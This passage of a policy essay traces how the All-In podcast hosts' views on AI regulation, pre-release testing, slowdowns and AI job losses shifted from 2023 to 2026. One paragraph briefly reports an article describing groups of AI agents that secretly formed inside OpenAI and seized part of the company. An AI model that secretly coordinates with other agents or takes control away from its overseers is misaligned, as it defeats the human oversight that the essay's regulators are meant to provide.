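By 2026 people were using "FDA for AI" as shorthand for approval before release. Sacks argued against the idea on 29 May in All-In's *Pope vs AI, Anthropic's Digital God, AI Job Loss Narrative Flips* (2026). He said that an agency that could approve models could also tell developers what to change, and that its definition of safety would soon expand to include disinformation and psychological harm, as he believed had happened with social media. He preferred competition among the five laboratories he counted as leading,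 and said he would use antitrust law "very aggressively" if one or two of them took over the market.

He now feared the agency itself, whereas in 2023 he had objected that nobody could write the test and that big donors would get favours. The rivalry with China had also become a larger part of his case. Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, reports his warning on 8 June that too much regulation could make the United States lose its lead of only six to nine months.

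Then, in July, he said he could support a regulator of sorts. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation (SRO) for American stockbrokers. The industry would pay for it, independent experts would run it, and the federal government would oversee it. Laboratories would submit their most advanced models 30 days before release. Submission would be voluntary at first and mandatory later. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development if it thought one necessary.

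In All-In's *Can the AI Industry Regulate Itself?* (2026), Sacks said this would be "infinitely better" than a new government agency, which he expected to become a "DMV for AI", after the American motor vehicle offices known for their queues. Speaking only for himself, he gave five conditions:

1. The body must represent startups and open-source developers as well as the biggest laboratories.
2. It should review only models that advance the state of the art.
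3. It should deal only with catastrophic risks, which for now he took to be cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
4. It should prove itself as a voluntary scheme before the law makes it compulsory.
5. It must replace a new agency, since adding one on top would defeat the purpose.

The third condition largely answers his own complaint from May. If a charter can keep an industry body away from disinformation, a statute could do the same for a government agency, though he would presumably say that agencies escape their limits more easily.

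The second is harder to defend. Sacks asked what new risk a model could pose if it was no more capable than existing ones. One answer is that existing models may be safe only because their owners control access to them. A downloadable model that only matched last year's best hacking system wouldn't raise the top benchmark score, but it would give those skills to anyone who removed its safeguards.

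The fifth is complicated because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA and approves its rules. An AI body modeled on FINRA would also need an agency to supervise it, and the hosts never settled which one or how much power it should have.

Sacks also suspected that Anthropic would treat the SRO as an "opening bid" and then push for something stricter. Amodei had called for an AI equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Sacks said the FAA takes five to nine years to certify an entirely new aircraft design, and he thought a similar process would make AI releases take years instead of months.

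In September Amodei called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. Sacks replied on about 13 September that if Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to slow down, they should go ahead, since the simplest way to avoid superintelligence was for the two of them "to agree not to build it". That opening resembles the pause letter, but Constantin reports that Sacks refused the two things he said the companies wanted in return, an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" and an approval process to replace product liability. He thought liability and market pressure already disciplined the companies.

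A company can slow down alone, but it won't want to while its competitors carry on, and competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law. The SRO he had been willing to support in July would have had the power to coordinate such a slowdown, and none of his five conditions addressed that power. Liability gives a company a reason to avoid harm that it could afford to pay for, but much less reason to worry about a catastrophe whose cost would exceed everything it owns.

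CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes Sacks as saying in mid-September, "I think this is becoming a panic." On 30 November, after Amodei appealed for a federal safety law, Sacks objected to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of the computation used to train a model. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he said that leading models use about 100 times as much and that the rule could burden smaller developers. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4's training used roughly twice the threshold, so the proposed limit is close to the one in the 2023 letter. A training run of that size still costs millions of dollars, so the rule would not affect the dorm-room founder Sacks had worried about in 2023, but it could well apply to companies trying to overtake the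 leaders.

So he has hardened against approval by the government, while accepting, on conditions, a compulsory industry review that he had not proposed in 2023.

### Palihapitiya drops the FDA

Palihapitiya's position changed the most. In April 2023 he wanted a government agency to test models before release, and in May 2023 he still backed some form of oversight. In May 2026, when Sacks criticised the idea of an FDA for AI, Palihapitiya did not defend it. "If the refs don't understand the game, you'll run over the game," he said, arguing that a company trying to dominate AI would want an oversight body that understood the technology less well than the company did.

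That is close to the opposite of his earlier view. In 2023 he had trusted specialist examiners to judge an agent within weeks.

In July, Palihapitiya said explicitly that he hoped the industry would set up Hassabis's body quickly, "superseding the need for federal oversight", although he expected the Commerce and Justice Departments to keep some role. He reasoned that a "torrent of money" would be spent trying to push both political parties into rules that favoured a few rich companies. Sacks had made much the same point to him in April 2023, and Palihapitiya hadn't answered it then. In July he didn't mention his old proposal or say when he had given it up.

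Palihapitiya gave up only the idea that the government should examine the models. Hassabis's plan keeps the core of what he had asked for in 2023, because experts would still examine the most powerful models before the public could use them, and the examination would eventually be compulsory. This may not solve the problem of money, since large laboratories can try to influence a body that their own industry pays for. Sacks's demand for seats for startups and open-source developers is meant to address that.

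By late summer he worried more about the campaign for safety than about the dangers it described. On 30 August he shared an article by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about three successive groups of AI agents that had secretly formed inside OpenAI, the last of which took over part of the company. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath Palihapitiya warns an OpenAI safety story will be used to shut* (2026) reproduces his post. He called the article "extremely meticulous" and predicted that people would use it to argue for shutting down open-source AI. He expected them to say that if laboratories can't control their own closed models, nobody could control the open ones.

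He described this argument as a pretext, but he had made a similar one in 2023, when he warned that anyone could tell an agent to hack a plane and wanted examiners to stop such programs before they reached the public. He didn't explain why the argument had become weaker as agents became more capable.

Palihapitiya most recently addressed the subject on 12 September, in response to Amodei's call for a slowdown. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath reads Anthropic's AI safety case as a competitive moat play* (2026) reports that he wrote that Amodei was making the case to stop open source and concentrate power in Anthropic. The sentence he quoted from Amodei was only about slowing the improvement of AI models. If only the leading developers slowed down, their rivals would have time to catch up, which would spread power more widely. His charge makes sense only if the slowdown also bound open-source developers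 or came with rules they couldn't meet.

Palihapitiya has a business interest in this debate. His software company, 8090, sells to large corporations. He said in May that its system can switch between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and that the company had begun preparing for open models.

He changed his mind about jobs as well. In 2023 he said AI could replace human judgment in some fields and that three or four people could build what once took a startup 40 or 50. In May 2026 he blamed the recent technology layoffs on years of overhiring, said AI was a convenient excuse, and argued that it "hasn't done anything measurable yet" for the companies paying for it. A month later he told The Axios Show that the AI jobs apocalypse was a myth (Constantin 2026, *Chamath Palihapitiya*). The two views are compatible if large companies adopt AI slowly, and he did argue in May that startups wouldn't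 displace firms such as JP Morgan or Boeing. But slow adoption would be a reason to expect job losses later rather than to call them a myth.

### Friedberg accepts a checkpoint

Friedberg argued in 2023 that the law should punish harmful acts and leave the tools unregulated. He missed the May 2026 discussion, but in July he gave the show's fullest defence of the SRO.

He said the industry recognised "that there needs to be some degree of oversight and checkpoints". He described a body of outside experts that would test models for cyber, biological and weapons risks and for social manipulation. The federal government would oversee the work but not control it. He thought this body could change its tests as fast as the technology changed. He contrasted it with California's attempt at AI legislation, whose requirements he thought hadn't made sense when legislators wrote them and no longer matched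 the technology a year later.

His position has clearly softened, as he now accepts that someone should inspect the tool before anyone misuses it, at least for the most serious risks. His list is also longer than Sacks's, though neither man remarked on the difference. It includes social manipulation, which is hard to separate from disinformation, and Sacks wanted to keep disinformation outside the body's authority.

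Friedberg has not changed his mind about open models. He agreed with Sacks that the new SRO "can't restrict open source", because small developers have less money to spend on compliance. This conflicts with his position on the SRO. Testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones, because a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers if a danger comes to light later, but nobody can withdraw one that thousands of people have already downloaded. If the SRO found that an open model gave real help with a biological weapon, it would have to either restrict the model or allow its release. Friedberg could say that only a few open models would ever be advanced enough for review, but he would still need to explain what the SRO should do about those.

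He also did not answer his own best objection from 2023. An American industry body has no more power than an American agency to stop an attacker who runs a model at home or on servers abroad.

According to the summary on the All-In website, he returned to AI safety, transparency and self-regulation in episode 286 (21 August). The summary doesn't give his conclusions, so his July remarks are the latest clear statement of his position.

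### Calacanis on jobs and self-regulation

Calacanis's position changed least. In April 2023 he described a sales program "eliminating a bunch of jobs", and by May 2026 he was forecasting "massive job displacement". He cited 8,000 layoffs at Meta and Amazon's plans to do without 600,000 future positions, and said that self-driving vehicles would put every taxi and truck driver out of work within ten years. He expected people who lost their jobs to start small companies with the help of AI, and the economy as a whole to grow. But he said the transition would be "extremely painful", and he told his co-hosts to show some humility about the people going through it.

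Sacks told him that he was offering anecdotes and predictions instead of data. In January Sacks had predicted that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed, and he now cited figures to support this. The Yale Budget Lab had found no discernible disruption of the labour market from AI. Job postings for software engineers were up 15% in a year, although AI was writing most new code. Programmers had saved about 1.1 billion changes to GitHub in the past month, compared with 1 billion in all of the previous year. Sacks argued that somebody had to manage all that code.

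The figures on postings are his best evidence. Sacks's optimism in 2023 depended on demand for software growing as fast as each programmer's output, and companies that advertise for more engineers do seem to want more software. The GitHub count is weaker evidence because it measures the amount of code, not the number of people needed to maintain it. He also cited an unemployment rate of 4.3% and called it near the lowest of their lifetimes. The rate was about 3.4% in April 2023, so it had risen during the years he was describing, though that doesn't show that AI caused the rise.

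Calacanis had less evidence. Chief executives may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and Sacks pointed out that analysts had accused the payments company Block of this. Layoffs at one company also don't show whether other companies are hiring. Self-driving cars are his strongest example because they already carry passengers, but the investor Bill Gurley, a guest on the show, disagreed even about those. He thought cheaper rides would increase demand so much that the number of human drivers might hold steady, even if people did only half the driving.

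The two sides disagreed partly because Sacks was talking about the total number of jobs up to 2026 and Calacanis mostly about particular occupations over the next decade, so both could be right. When Palihapitiya said that nobody asks Amazon's warehouse workers whether they want their jobs, Calacanis replied that the workers might need those jobs, and a rise in postings for software engineers wouldn't help them much.

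Calacanis opened the July discussion of Hassabis's plan for regulation by playing a clip of himself calling for the industry to agree on a set of tests, and he invited Friedberg to congratulate him on "nailing it again". He deserves some credit, since he had argued for self-regulation in April 2023. But in the clip he asks companies to "self certify each model", which would let each one judge its own work. Hassabis wanted independent experts to judge the models, under federal oversight and eventually with the force of law.
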